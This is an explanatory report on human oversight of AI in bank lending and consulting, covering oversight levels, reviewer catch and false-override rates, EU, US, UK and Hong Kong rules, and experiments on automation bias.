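# Human Oversight and Human Roles When AI Works Inside Banks and Consulting Firms

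## What human oversight means in a bank or a consulting firm

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch what an AI system does, judge its output, and can change or stop it when it goes wrong. Banks, lenders and consulting firms now use AI in much of their daily work, and most of them say that a person stays in charge. But that person's control can take very different forms. A loan officer may read a whole file before deciding, while a manager may approve a model's settings once a year and never see a customer's file.

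In banks, models estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, suggest investments, and screen payments for signs of fraud or money laundering. Employees clear the resulting alerts or pass them on. Chatbots answer customers' questions. Consulting firms use language models to search documents, analyse data and draft reports for clients. Both kinds of firm also use AI agents, systems that carry out a sequence of actions with software tools to reach a goal. An agent might collect a borrower's accounts, calculate the usual ratios and draft the credit memo.

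How much a person does can differ from one product to the next. BaFin's *When an algorithm decides on the loan* (2023) describes the German financial supervisor's own review of the market. Some banks had fully automated their instalment loans, and their employees mostly took part only when the client was new. For building loans, employees still verified the applicant's data and the value of the collateral, even when the bank issued its decision within minutes. Corporate loans above a certain risk threshold needed a second vote, with employees involved.

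### One loan application

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the steps German banks follow for consumer loans of up to about one million euros, based on documents, a roundtable and interviews with 19 experts. People apply online or at a branch, where a front-desk adviser can help them enter their income and expenses correctly. The bank's system then uses an internal rating and a credit score from an outside agency, in Germany usually Schufa. The internal rating is based on the bank's own data, such as the applicant's account history. The credit score reflects past payment defaults, current loans and the number of credit cards.

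The system uses these to calculate the applicant's creditworthiness and shows a traffic light. Green means the adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means the adviser should reject it. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, so the adviser passes the application to a risk analyst, who looks at further criteria and decides largely independently of the system.

The technology behind the light is simple. The people Züger and colleagues interviewed said it consists of if-then rules that follow management's instructions, with no machine learning, although some of the staff who used it every day called it AI. BaFin, however, names logistic regression as a typical technique and counts it as machine learning. This statistical method turns a weighted sum of the applicant's characteristics into a probability. In either case, a specialist can work out why the light turned red.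 An unintelligible model is therefore probably not the main cause of any problems with oversight here, so it makes sense to look first at who is allowed to do what.

An adviser's authority depends heavily on the colour of the light. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary of the same research by the Berlin institute that led it, reports that advisers have no authority to decide where the data are clear. They can still start a manual process for an unusual case. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment easily covered the gap, but the system recorded him as having no income.

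An applicant like him gets a proper review only if an adviser notices that his case is unusual and knows whom to ask. Low-confidence decisions go to the analyst, who has wide discretion, while wrong decisions made with high confidence go to the adviser, who has the least power to change them. Someone who applies online may not deal with an adviser at all.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

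The European Commission's 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI use three terms for levels of human involvement, and each applies somewhere in the traffic-light process.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve or decide each case before it takes effect, as with the yellow applications. With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. A bank would work this way if green and red lights took effect automatically while a risk team watched the approval and default rates and intervened when either changed unexpectedly. With a human in command, people decide whether, where and within what limits the AI is used, and can stop it. In the loan process, management writes the rules, chooses the products they apply to and can switch the system off.

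A single bank can have all three at once, and the people in command determine how much the person in the loop has to do. Suppose 1,000 applications arrive in a month and 200 fall in the yellow band. If management narrows the band so that only 50 do, the analyst keeps the same formal powers, but the system now makes three quarters of the decisions she used to make.

These terms are not used consistently. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, match the level of oversight to risk, based on the model's influence on the decision and the damage a wrong decision would do. They accept a human on the loop for fraud detection and say that credit approval typically needs a human in the loop. Yet their worked example of a bank loan calls for a human in command, because both influence and damage are high. In it, a loan officer has the final say on applications and can also pause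 the system if it shows systematic bias. They thus treat "in command" as the strictest form of control. Under the plainer definition given above, a bank could truthfully say that it has humans in command even if nobody there looks at a single application. When a firm uses the phrase, readers should ask which meaning it intends.

Züger and colleagues would also broaden "in the loop" to cover everyone whose work significantly affects the quality of the decisions, including those who build and revise the system. That is reasonable, since the people who write the rules affect more loans than any analyst does. But the narrow sense is more useful for asking whether somebody looked at a particular customer's case.

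### Five conditions

None of these arrangements alone guarantees meaningful oversight, because the person may be unable or unwilling to intervene. Oversight is meaningful when that person has the authority, information, competence, time and incentive to change the outcome.

Similar lists appear in the research literature. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions: causal power (she can make a relevant difference), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation), self-control (she can choose an action and follow it through) and fitting intentions (she wants to reduce the risk). The paper leaves competence out of the definition because a competent person is more likely to meet these conditions, and it treats time pressure as undermining them. It is more practical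 for a firm to list competence and time separately, because a bank deals with competence by hiring and training, and with time by employing enough people.

Each condition comes with a question an outsider could ask the firm. The last column draws on the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions to assess themselves. Most of it also applies to a bank.

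| Condition | Question for the firm | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can the reviewer change the outcome, and does the change stand? | A task description that mentions overriding; a power to halt the whole system without reprisal |
| Information | Does the reviewer see the facts of the case and the reasons for the recommendation? | Plain-language summaries of the reasons; confidence scores |
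| Competence | Could the reviewer decide this case well with the system switched off? | A current list of the skills each role needs; regular tests without the system |
| Time | How many cases must the reviewer close in a shift, and how long does a careful review take? | A maximum workload per shift; no other duties during reviews |
| Incentive | What happens to the reviewer after an override, and after letting an error through? | Performance measures that include error detection; analysis of causes after a failure instead of blame |

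The formal answers to these questions can be misleading. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and its advisers were formally allowed to change the result. According to EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for this kind of option, which exists but makes no real difference when used.

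Explanations can also fail to improve oversight. EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments using a machine's recommendations. When a recommendation was wrong and had a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose significantly less accurately. A bank that adds a short explanation to each red light may therefore make its staff trust the system more, and it would have to check whether they also find more mistakes.

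The same questions apply in a consulting firm. A partner who signs a client report drafted by an AI tool has the authority she needs, but she also needs a draft she can trace back to its sources and enough time to check it. If the draft reaches her the evening before the client meeting, she has little time for that, and her signature mostly determines who is blamed for any errors.

### An analyst with authority and little else

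A harder case is a risk analyst who is free to approve or refuse any application that reaches her, but whose bonus depends on how many files she closes. The bank never tells her how the loans turned out.

She has authority and access to the file. She can take as long as she likes over it, but every extra quarter of an hour costs her money, so in practice she lacks both the time and the incentive for a careful review. She may also lack competence, which is less obvious. Without seeing outcomes, she cannot learn which of her reasons for trusting or distrusting an applicant are sound, and she could apply the same mistaken rule for ten years without knowing it. Even if the bank shared everything it had, her information would be incomplete, because nobody learns whether an applicant whom the bank refused would have repaid.

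Her pay also influences her decisions. Züger and colleagues note that a bonus for accurate forecasts may make staff cautious, while a bonus for the volume of credit may make them bolder. A bonus for speed favours whichever decision takes less work, so if an approval requires a written justification and a refusal only a tick in a box, she will tend to refuse. Sterz and colleagues see a similar danger in making overseers file a report whenever they depart from the system's output, because those who expect to have no good explanation may leave the output unchanged.

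Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices on a large scale. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices and in theory had the power and understanding to override them. According to the EDPS, many passed them on without proper review because internal targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

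So the analyst does not provide meaningful oversight, although she would pass an inspection that looked only at her powers. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, draws a similar line. In *Meaningful human involvement*, which discusses recruitment software, the test is whether a person with "authority, discretion and competence" really influences the decision or simply applies the system's result. In one case, job candidates are scored red, amber or green. The manager studies the green candidates but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them, and the regulator treats those rejections as fully automated.

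The analyst is still of some use. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and even a hurried expert may spot an income with an extra zero. More formal authority would not improve her work, but a different bonus and regular reports on how her loans performed might, and neither looks expensive.

### Overrides, good and bad

An override is a person's decision that differs from the AI's recommendation, such as approving the man with the severance payment after the AI gave him a red light. An analyst's decision on a yellow application is not strictly an override, because the AI made no clear recommendation. A bank that counts overrides will therefore miss much of what its analysts do.

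People can rely on a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An adviser shows it when he approves a green application even though somebody has plainly entered the applicant's yearly income as monthly income. Sterz and colleagues note that the bias is especially likely with a reliable system, because people can then reasonably turn to other tasks. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. If the system predicts defaults better than an adviser does, he shows this aversion when he sees one green loan default and from then on turns down green applicants on instinct.

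The best reason to override is usually soft information, meaning knowledge about a customer that is hard to code as data, such as the reason for a drop in income. The man's severance agreement is an example. Soft information is hard for a bank to manage because it can look like prejudice to an outsider. One business adviser told Züger and colleagues about credit staff who turn down a customer because the bank once had a default in the same sector. Those staff would also say they have information the system lacks. The bank often can't tell from a single file who is right, so it has to compare many decisions with their outcomes.

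Two figures help with that comparison. The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate is the share of its right recommendations that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer who corrects 6 of them has a catch rate of 60%. If she also changes 9 of the 90 right ones to wrong ones, her false override rate is only 10%, but the bank ends up with 13 wrong decisions instead of 10. When the system is mostly right, a reviewer who catches most of its errors and has a low false override rate can still add more errors than she removes.

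### Overseeing AI and keeping human roles

Everything so far concerns control over the AI. When firms and their staff talk about keeping people involved, they often mean that staff should keep their jobs, their skills and real decisions in their work. Introducing AI to support staff so that they keep all three is called human-centred deployment. A firm can achieve human-centred deployment and control over the AI independently of each other.

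A lender might fully automate its small instalment loans and employ almost no loan officers. A handful of specialists set the limits, check a sample of the decisions (the EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example) and stop the system when something looks wrong. If they meet the five conditions, the lender may oversee its AI quite well. A bank with a large branch network might instead keep many advisers, who type in the data, read out the colour of the light and explain it to the customer. If they cannot depart from the light or send a doubtful case to someone who can, their jobs add almost nothing to the bank's control over the system.

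Oversight can also be a poor job. Sterz and colleagues draw on work psychology, which finds that people are more motivated when their work has variety, a recognisable result, visible importance, autonomy and feedback. An employee who spends all day clearing mostly false alerts has few of these. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies work-design theory to the overseer's position, links job quality to control, because a motivating and satisfying job could make overseers more likely to intend to do it properly.

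The two aims overlap most clearly on competence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) mainly warns that long use of AI erodes the abilities that oversight needs, including critical thinking and noticing when something is wrong. This is a form of deskilling, the loss of a person's ability to do a task because a machine now does it. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to counter it with training, task rotation and procedures that keep people's professional skills in use.

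This gives a bank a reason to keep some people, though not all, deciding loans themselves even where the system could do it. The lender with its handful of specialists depends on people who learned to judge a borrower unaided, and if it no longer trains any, it has to hire them from banks that still do.

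## What laws and financial supervisors require

A lender can usually automate small loans lawfully with a few specialists monitoring the system, even in the European Union (EU), which has the most detailed rules. Some rules provide for human involvement in individual decisions. Others require the firm to control the process as a whole, and still others hold a named manager accountable for it. A firm can meet one kind of rule and still fail to meet another.

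### When a credit score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the law's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A firm may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. The person can then demand at least human intervention and a chance to express a view and contest the decision.

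Article 22 does not require a person to take part in every loan decision. A lender that can rely on an exception may refuse 1,000 applicants overnight without anyone reading their files, and must provide human review only to those who ask for it. A lender without an exception has to make sure its decisions are not "solely" automated. The cheapest way to try is to add an employee to the process between the score and the refusal letter.

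The Court of Justice of the EU considered a related argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A woman in Germany was refused a loan after the credit agency Schufa sent the lender negative information about her. She asked Schufa to show her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. Schufa told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that its business partners made the decisions about contracts. If that was right, Schufa had made no decision and Article 22 did not apply to it.

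The Court disagreed. Article 22 applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. Schufa calculated this automatically, which met the second condition. For the third, the Court relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Where a bank "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Article 22 then prohibits it unless an exception applies, whether or not anyone complains.

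The Court was concerned that the agency would not have to explain anything to the applicant if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The bank could not explain the score either, because it generally does not know how the agency calculated it.

The Court's reasoning also weakens the case for relying on a nominal human reviewer, although the Court did not discuss one. It looked at how far the bank's action depended on the score, and that dependence is unchanged when a clerk refuses nearly everyone with a low score. The agency has already made what the law treats as a decision before the clerk opens the file. An analyst who often departs from the score is different, because the score then no longer determines the outcome. The EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on Article 22 apply a similar test to the bank's own decision. They do not accept a token gesture as human involvement,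 and they expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result.

The Court set no percentage, so a bank that approves a fifth of its low scorers cannot be sure whether it still draws strongly on the score. The argument about the gap also depended on an outside agency being involved. If a bank uses only its own internal rating, the question is whether its employee is really involved in the decision. In the traffic-light process, the risk analysts who decide the yellow applications would probably meet that test, but the front-desk advisers probably would not, because they have no authority over clear cases.

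### What the applicant can find out

An applicant who wants a person to review her case needs to know what to object to. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU considered the case of a woman who was refused a €10-a-month contract by a mobile operator that relied on an automated credit assessment from the agency Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

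The Court of Justice took a less technical approach, holding that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The man with the severance payment, for example, might learn that the system would have approved his loan with a recorded income of €1,800 a month instead of zero, and so see the error at once.

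A firm that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs secrecy against access case by case. Austria could not exclude access in every case involving a trade secret.

The Court linked the explanation to the right to contest, since people who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot challenge it effectively. But the GDPR right to an explanation covers only automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22, so a bank with a genuine human reviewer may owe applicants less explanation than a bank without one.

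The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive narrows that gap by covering creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. Consumers can ask for an explanation, give their own view and request a review. Member states were due to apply these rules from 20 November 2026.

Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting firms rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. This would help lenders, who otherwise have to explain why automation is "necessary" for decisions loan officers made for decades. The EU's data protection authorities wanted the changes clarified, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*. The digital rights network EDRi noted in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text in the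 Council, where member states negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure.

The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Parliament had not yet agreed its own, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Negotiations cannot start until Parliament does, so Article 22 still applies in its original wording.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists these uses, including evaluating a person's creditworthiness and establishing a credit score. The credit entry excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. It also covers only natural persons, so it doesn't apply to scoring a company for a corporate loan. Annex III also covers recruitment, which would include a consulting firm's tool for screening job applicants, but it doesn't list drafting consulting reports.

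Some consumer lending may also fall outside the Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce its output, and the preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. A traffic-light system made of if-then rules may therefore not count as AI, although Article 22 of the GDPR covers any automated processing. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, which may clarify some of the boundaries.

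Article 14 deals with how the provider, the company that develops the system, must design it. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the firm using it, or do both. The people in charge of oversight must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

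| What Article 14 requires the system to make possible | What this could mean for a loan |
|---|---|
| Understanding its abilities and limits, and monitoring it for anomalies | The analyst knows that it handles one-off payments badly |
| Staying aware of automation bias | Training includes confident recommendations that are wrong |
| Interpreting the output correctly | She knows whether "8%" is the risk of default over one year or over the whole loan |
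| Deciding not to use it, or disregarding, overriding or reversing its output | She can approve a red application |
| Intervening in its operation or stopping it safely | The risk team can halt approvals when an income feed fails |

These requirements cover what the overseer must be able to do, but Article 14 does not require her to look at every application. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, the Act generally requires at least two competent people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it, but this rule does not apply to credit.

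Article 26 covers the deployer, the firm that uses the system. A bank that develops its own scoring model can be both provider and deployer. As a deployer, it must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative.

The bank must also monitor the system, suspend its use if the system presents a risk, report serious incidents and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell applicants when a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. Before using such a system on its own staff, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives. A bank that complies with the internal-governance rules in financial law is treated as fulfilling the monitoring duty, so the duty's effect will depend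 largely on how strictly financial supervisors apply those rules.

Articles 14 and 26 together address authority, information and competence, three of the five conditions for meaningful oversight. They do not mention the other two, the reviewer's time and incentives, unless "support" includes them, so an analyst whose bonus depends on closing files quickly might well satisfy the wording of Article 26.

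None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but that July the European Parliament and Council of the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervisory structures. For Annex III systems, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for both providers and deployers, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected.

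The same amendment softened a duty that was already in force. Firms previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff working with AI had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to support its development. The duty also applies to consulting firms and to systems that are not high-risk, but a firm can probably meet it by training staff without testing whether they can spot errors.

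### The United States, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong

US federal law has no general equivalent of Article 22. Its main protection for a refused borrower is the adverse-action notice required by the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. The lender must give the specific principal reasons for a refusal, or tell the applicant that she can request them. It cannot say only that she failed to reach the required score. The rule is the same whether a person or a model made the decision, and it does not entitle the applicant to a human review.

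US bank supervisors focus on the model. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance centered on "effective challenge". This means that informed people who are independent enough to be objective examine a model's assumptions and limits, and have enough influence to get it changed. The agencies also expect banks to validate models and compare their forecasts with actual outcomes. The people doing this work may never read an individual application. The US Treasury's voluntary 2026 AI risk framework for financial firms also works through controls on the firm's use of AI.

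The United Kingdom also holds senior bank managers personally accountable. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each has a written statement of responsibilities, and if the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also expects banks that use internal models for their capital requirements to make a senior manager responsible for model risk. This gives one person a strong reason to care about the whole process, but it does not require anyone to check each loan.

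The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moved UK data protection law away from the EU text by replacing the UK's version of Article 22. It permits solely automated decisions more widely, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. People can still ask for human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and the ICO's red, amber and green example is based on this idea.

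Hong Kong's securities regulator goes further for investment recommendations, advice and research, which its 2024 circular on generative AI language models treats as high-risk. The regulator expects a human in the loop to check the model's output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user. The firm must also validate and monitor the model, and senior management remains responsible for its use.

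| Rules | Review of each case | Control of the whole process | Named responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | On request, where the firm relies on an exception | Partly, through safeguards against error and discrimination | No |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26, from December 2027 | No, but the overseer must be able to override | Yes | Assigned overseers, with no personal liability under these articles |
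| US model-risk guidance and adverse-action rules | No, but applicants can get reasons for a refusal | Yes | No |
| UK senior-manager and data protection rules | On request, for solely automated decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Hong Kong securities regulator's circular | Yes, for advice and other high-risk uses | Yes | Senior management, without one person for AI |

### Supervisors' doubts about checking each output

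Hong Kong's approach conflicts with a view that some international and British officials expressed in 2026. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, an article by the trade news service Risk.net, reports comments by executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally. According to the article's summary, they consider human oversight of individual outputs inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI, and want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire process, as they would have done before using the technology.

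That is the journalist's wording, and it is about generative AI. It is not evidence that either institution objects to a loan officer reviewing a credit score.

A good argument for their position is that someone who reads one output at a time cannot see that a system refuses applicants from one district unusually often, or that its answers became worse after an update. If a bank's chatbot sends 50,000 messages a day, a person cannot read them all carefully. AI agents make review even harder because they may take many steps before anyone sees a result. A firm that regards the reviewer as its main safeguard may also spend less on testing the system.

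But a manager who controls only the process misses other errors. Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans in a month, and the system wrongly refuses 20 of them because it records a severance payment as no income. Those refusals lower the approval rate by 0.2 percentage points, which the manager would probably take for ordinary variation. A reviewer who reads the refused files has a chance of noticing each mistake. A good average is also little help to an applicant who was wrongly refused and lost the flat she wanted to buy.

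The two kinds of control catch different mistakes, so the officials' objection applies most strongly to a firm that relies only on case review. A manager who is really responsible for the whole process might have people read every refusal above a certain amount and only a sample of the rest.

### What the rules leave open

None of these rules states how well a reviewer must perform, such as by setting a minimum catch rate or a maximum false override rate. Article 14 requires "effective" oversight but sets no test for it. The reviewer in the earlier example, who added more errors than she removed, could have all the authority and training that Article 26 requires. She would also meet the ICO's test, which is whether the person really influences the decision.

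The rules also set no minimum time per file and no maximum number of files per shift. The technical standards for the AI Act may add detail, but Data Protection Report describes them as a way for providers to show compliance, so they may affect the analyst's software interface more than her workload. For now, a bank has to choose its own performance measures, and a supervisor who thinks the oversight is poor has no agreed figure to measure it against.

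These rules give jobs even weaker protection. Article 22 protects the person the decision is about, and the UK regime requires an accountable manager but no particular number of loan officers. Hong Kong's circular creates some work for reviewers but lets the firm decide how many it needs. The AI Act gives workers a right to information about certain systems but no veto, and nothing in its Article 26 would stop a bank from closing all its front-desk adviser positions and assigning oversight to five specialists. Employees who want to keep their jobs or their part in the decisions must rely mainly on employment law and collective agreements.

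## The arguments for and against keeping people in the process

The law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) found in *Humans in the Loop* that policymakers who require human involvement rarely specify what the person is there to achieve. The paper lists nine roles a person might play, which serve six broader purposes. The role determines what the person needs. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who only explains decisions has to understand them but needs no power over them.

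| Purpose | Roles in the list | Example in a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Corrective | An analyst approves an applicant whom the system wrongly refused |
| Bearing responsibility | Accountability; stand-in (the person's presence shows that the firm has done something about the risk) | A named officer signs the credit decision |
| Hearing the customer | Justificatory (giving reasons); dignitary (treating the customer as a person); interface (helping the customer use the system) | An adviser explains a refusal and listens to the reply |
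| Keeping the service running when the machine fails | Resilience | Staff decide urgent loans by hand during an outage |
| Slowing decisions | Friction | A large payment waits for a person's approval |
| Preserving jobs | "Warm body" | A branch keeps its adviser for the adviser's sake |

One employee often has several of these roles at once, so people can mistakenly use a good argument for one role to justify another.

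### Correcting errors

The most common argument for keeping people in the process is that AI makes mistakes and people can recognise some of them. This argument also depends on the often unstated premise that reviewers do more good by changing wrong recommendations than harm by changing right ones.

Crootof and colleagues divide a reviewer's corrective role into three tasks: fixing plain mistakes, adjusting recommendations that suit most people but not the person at hand, and counteracting bias. Counteracting bias is the hardest, because a biased recommendation can be statistically accurate and still conflict with a society's values.

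The second task is common in lending. One banker told Züger and colleagues about a home loan he had never expected his bank to make, to parents on parental leave. An employee found their situation understandable, and the bank handled the application manually. Züger and colleagues propose adding a tenth role, "special case handling", in which the employee notices that the system cannot deal with a case at all.

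Michigan's unemployment agency shows what can happen without a reviewer. Its MIDAS system flagged people for benefit fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread. If nobody replied, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93% of these fully automated findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. Because this was not an experiment, the reviewed cases may have differed in other ways. Reviewers probably still explain some of so large a gap, although a 44% error rate is terrible too.

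The main objection is that pairing a person with a machine does not simply combine their strengths. Crootof and colleagues call the belief that it does the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Adding a machine changes the person's job. A loan officer who used to decide cases now watches for rare mistakes, and people are bad at staying vigilant for long. She also makes her own mistakes. Whether the argument holds therefore depends on the data.

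### When a reviewer adds value

Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors, which is her catch rate, and each correction avoids a loss *A*. In the remaining cases the AI is right, and she changes a share *f* of them to wrong decisions, which is her false override rate. Each of those changes causes a loss *B*. If reviewing a case costs *K*, she adds value when

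*c* × *e* × *A* > *f* × (1 − *e*) × *B* + *K*

The left side is the loss she avoids in an average case, and the right side is the loss she causes plus the cost of her time. The table applies this to 10,000 applications, assuming that all errors cost the same and that review is free.

| AI error rate | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors fixed | Errors created | Change in total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
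| 5% | 40% | 3% | 200 | 285 | +85 |
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 200 | 95 | −105 |
| 1% | 40% | 1% | 40 | 99 | +59 |

When the AI is right 95% of the time, the false override rate applies to nineteen times as many cases as the catch rate. The reviewer in the last two rows has the same skill in both, but she goes from useful to harmful because the more accurate AI leaves her fewer errors to find.

Under the same simple assumptions, she fixes more errors than she introduces only if more than half of her overrides are right. With a 40% catch rate, her false override rate therefore has to stay below about 2.1% when the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and below about 0.4% when it is wrong in 1%. In the second row, 200 of her 295 overrides are right, but in the third only 40 of 139 are.

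Wrongly refusing a loan and wrongly approving one rarely cause equal losses. Suppose a bank loses €500 in profit when it refuses a good borrower and €5,000 when it lends to a bad one. An analyst who rereads only the refusals must rescue more than ten good borrowers for every bad one she approves if her review is to raise the bank's profit. Applicants would calculate this differently, because someone who loses a flat over a wrong refusal may lose far more than €500, and that loss never appears in the bank's accounts. Somebody therefore has to decide whose losses to count before applying the formula.

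Review also costs money. At €10 a file, checking all 10,000 applications costs €100,000. The reviewer in the second row removes a net 105 errors, so her review pays for itself only if the average error costs more than about €950.

A bank can do much better by choosing which applications the reviewer reads. Suppose the AI is unsure about 1,000 of them and wrong in 20% of those. If she still corrects 40% of the AI's errors and spoils 1% of its correct decisions, she fixes 80 errors and creates 8. The review costs €10,000, or less than €140 for each error removed on balance. This is the argument for the yellow light, although it does nothing for applicants whom the AI refuses with high confidence.

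Neither rate is fixed, so a lender has to measure both itself or take them from field experiments. They may also change when the AI changes.

### Better AI and less attentive reviewers

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses an economic model to explain why a better AI might lower the catch rate. In the model, a recruiter has to hire or reject a candidate who is either good or bad, and the AI gives the candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. Good candidates get the score *s* with probability density *a s*^(*a*−1), and bad ones with density *a*(1 − *s*)^(*a*−1), where *a* is the AI's precision. At *a* = 1 the scores contain no information, and as *a* grows, good candidates cluster near 1 and bad ones near 0.

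The recruiter can decide from the score alone or study the candidate at a cost *C*. A right decision is worth 1 to him, and studying always leads to one in this model, so studying is worth 1 − *C*. He studies a candidate only if, after seeing the score, he puts the chance that the candidate is good between *C* and 1 − *C*. Otherwise the score is convincing enough that he follows it. A more precise AI gives convincing scores more often, so he studies fewer people, and he follows a few convincing scores that are wrong.

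An example with half the candidates good and *C* = 0.1 shows the effect:

| Precision *a* | AI alone is right | Recruiter studies | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 80% of candidates | 1.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 41% of candidates | 1.6% |

In this model, the final decisions get worse even though the AI makes half as many errors. As the AI improves from useless to perfect, the accuracy of the final decisions falls and then rises. A recruiter with a useless AI has to study every candidate, and one with a perfect AI doesn't need to study any. The worst results lie somewhere in between. Even algorithm aversion helps, because a recruiter who underrates the AI studies more candidates.

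Much of this depends on assuming that effort always produces the right answer, which makes the false override rate zero. Dell'Acqua accepts that this is unrealistic. He says that if effort could fail, the curve would be J-shaped, so accuracy would still dip but would end higher than it started.

The recruiter's choice is also reasonable. In the example, he does half as much work, his error rate rises by 0.6 percentage points, and the value of his decisions minus his effort rises from 0.91 to 0.94. A firm that pays for his time might gladly accept that trade. It becomes a problem when an error harms the firm or the customer far more than it harms the reviewer, as with the analyst whose bonus depends on closing files.

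Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters hired through an online freelance platform. Each assessed 44 applications for a software job and had to pick out the people with strong mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested its participants' mathematics, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or one that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. The recruiters practised with feedback on the first 12 applications and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

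| Group | Followed the AI | Time per application | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| 75% AI | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| 85% AI | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Over 99% AI | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Dell'Acqua concludes that a worse AI can lead to better decisions. There is fairly strong evidence that recruiters with the 75% AI put in more effort than those with the 85% AI, at least in time spent, though clicks per application hardly differed. The evidence on accuracy is weak. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance (p = 0.52), and the difference on a ten-point scale that also accounts for recruiters' confidence is only borderline significant (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

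For a bank, it matters more how the recruiters compare with the AI alone. Recruiters with the 85% AI could have been right about 85% of the time by accepting all its recommendations, but they were right only 74% of the time. They rejected about 26 of every 100 recommendations although only about 15 were wrong, so at least 11 of those rejections were mistakes. However inattentive they were, they did worse than the AI because they overrode it too often, so by the condition above, the firm would have been better off without them.

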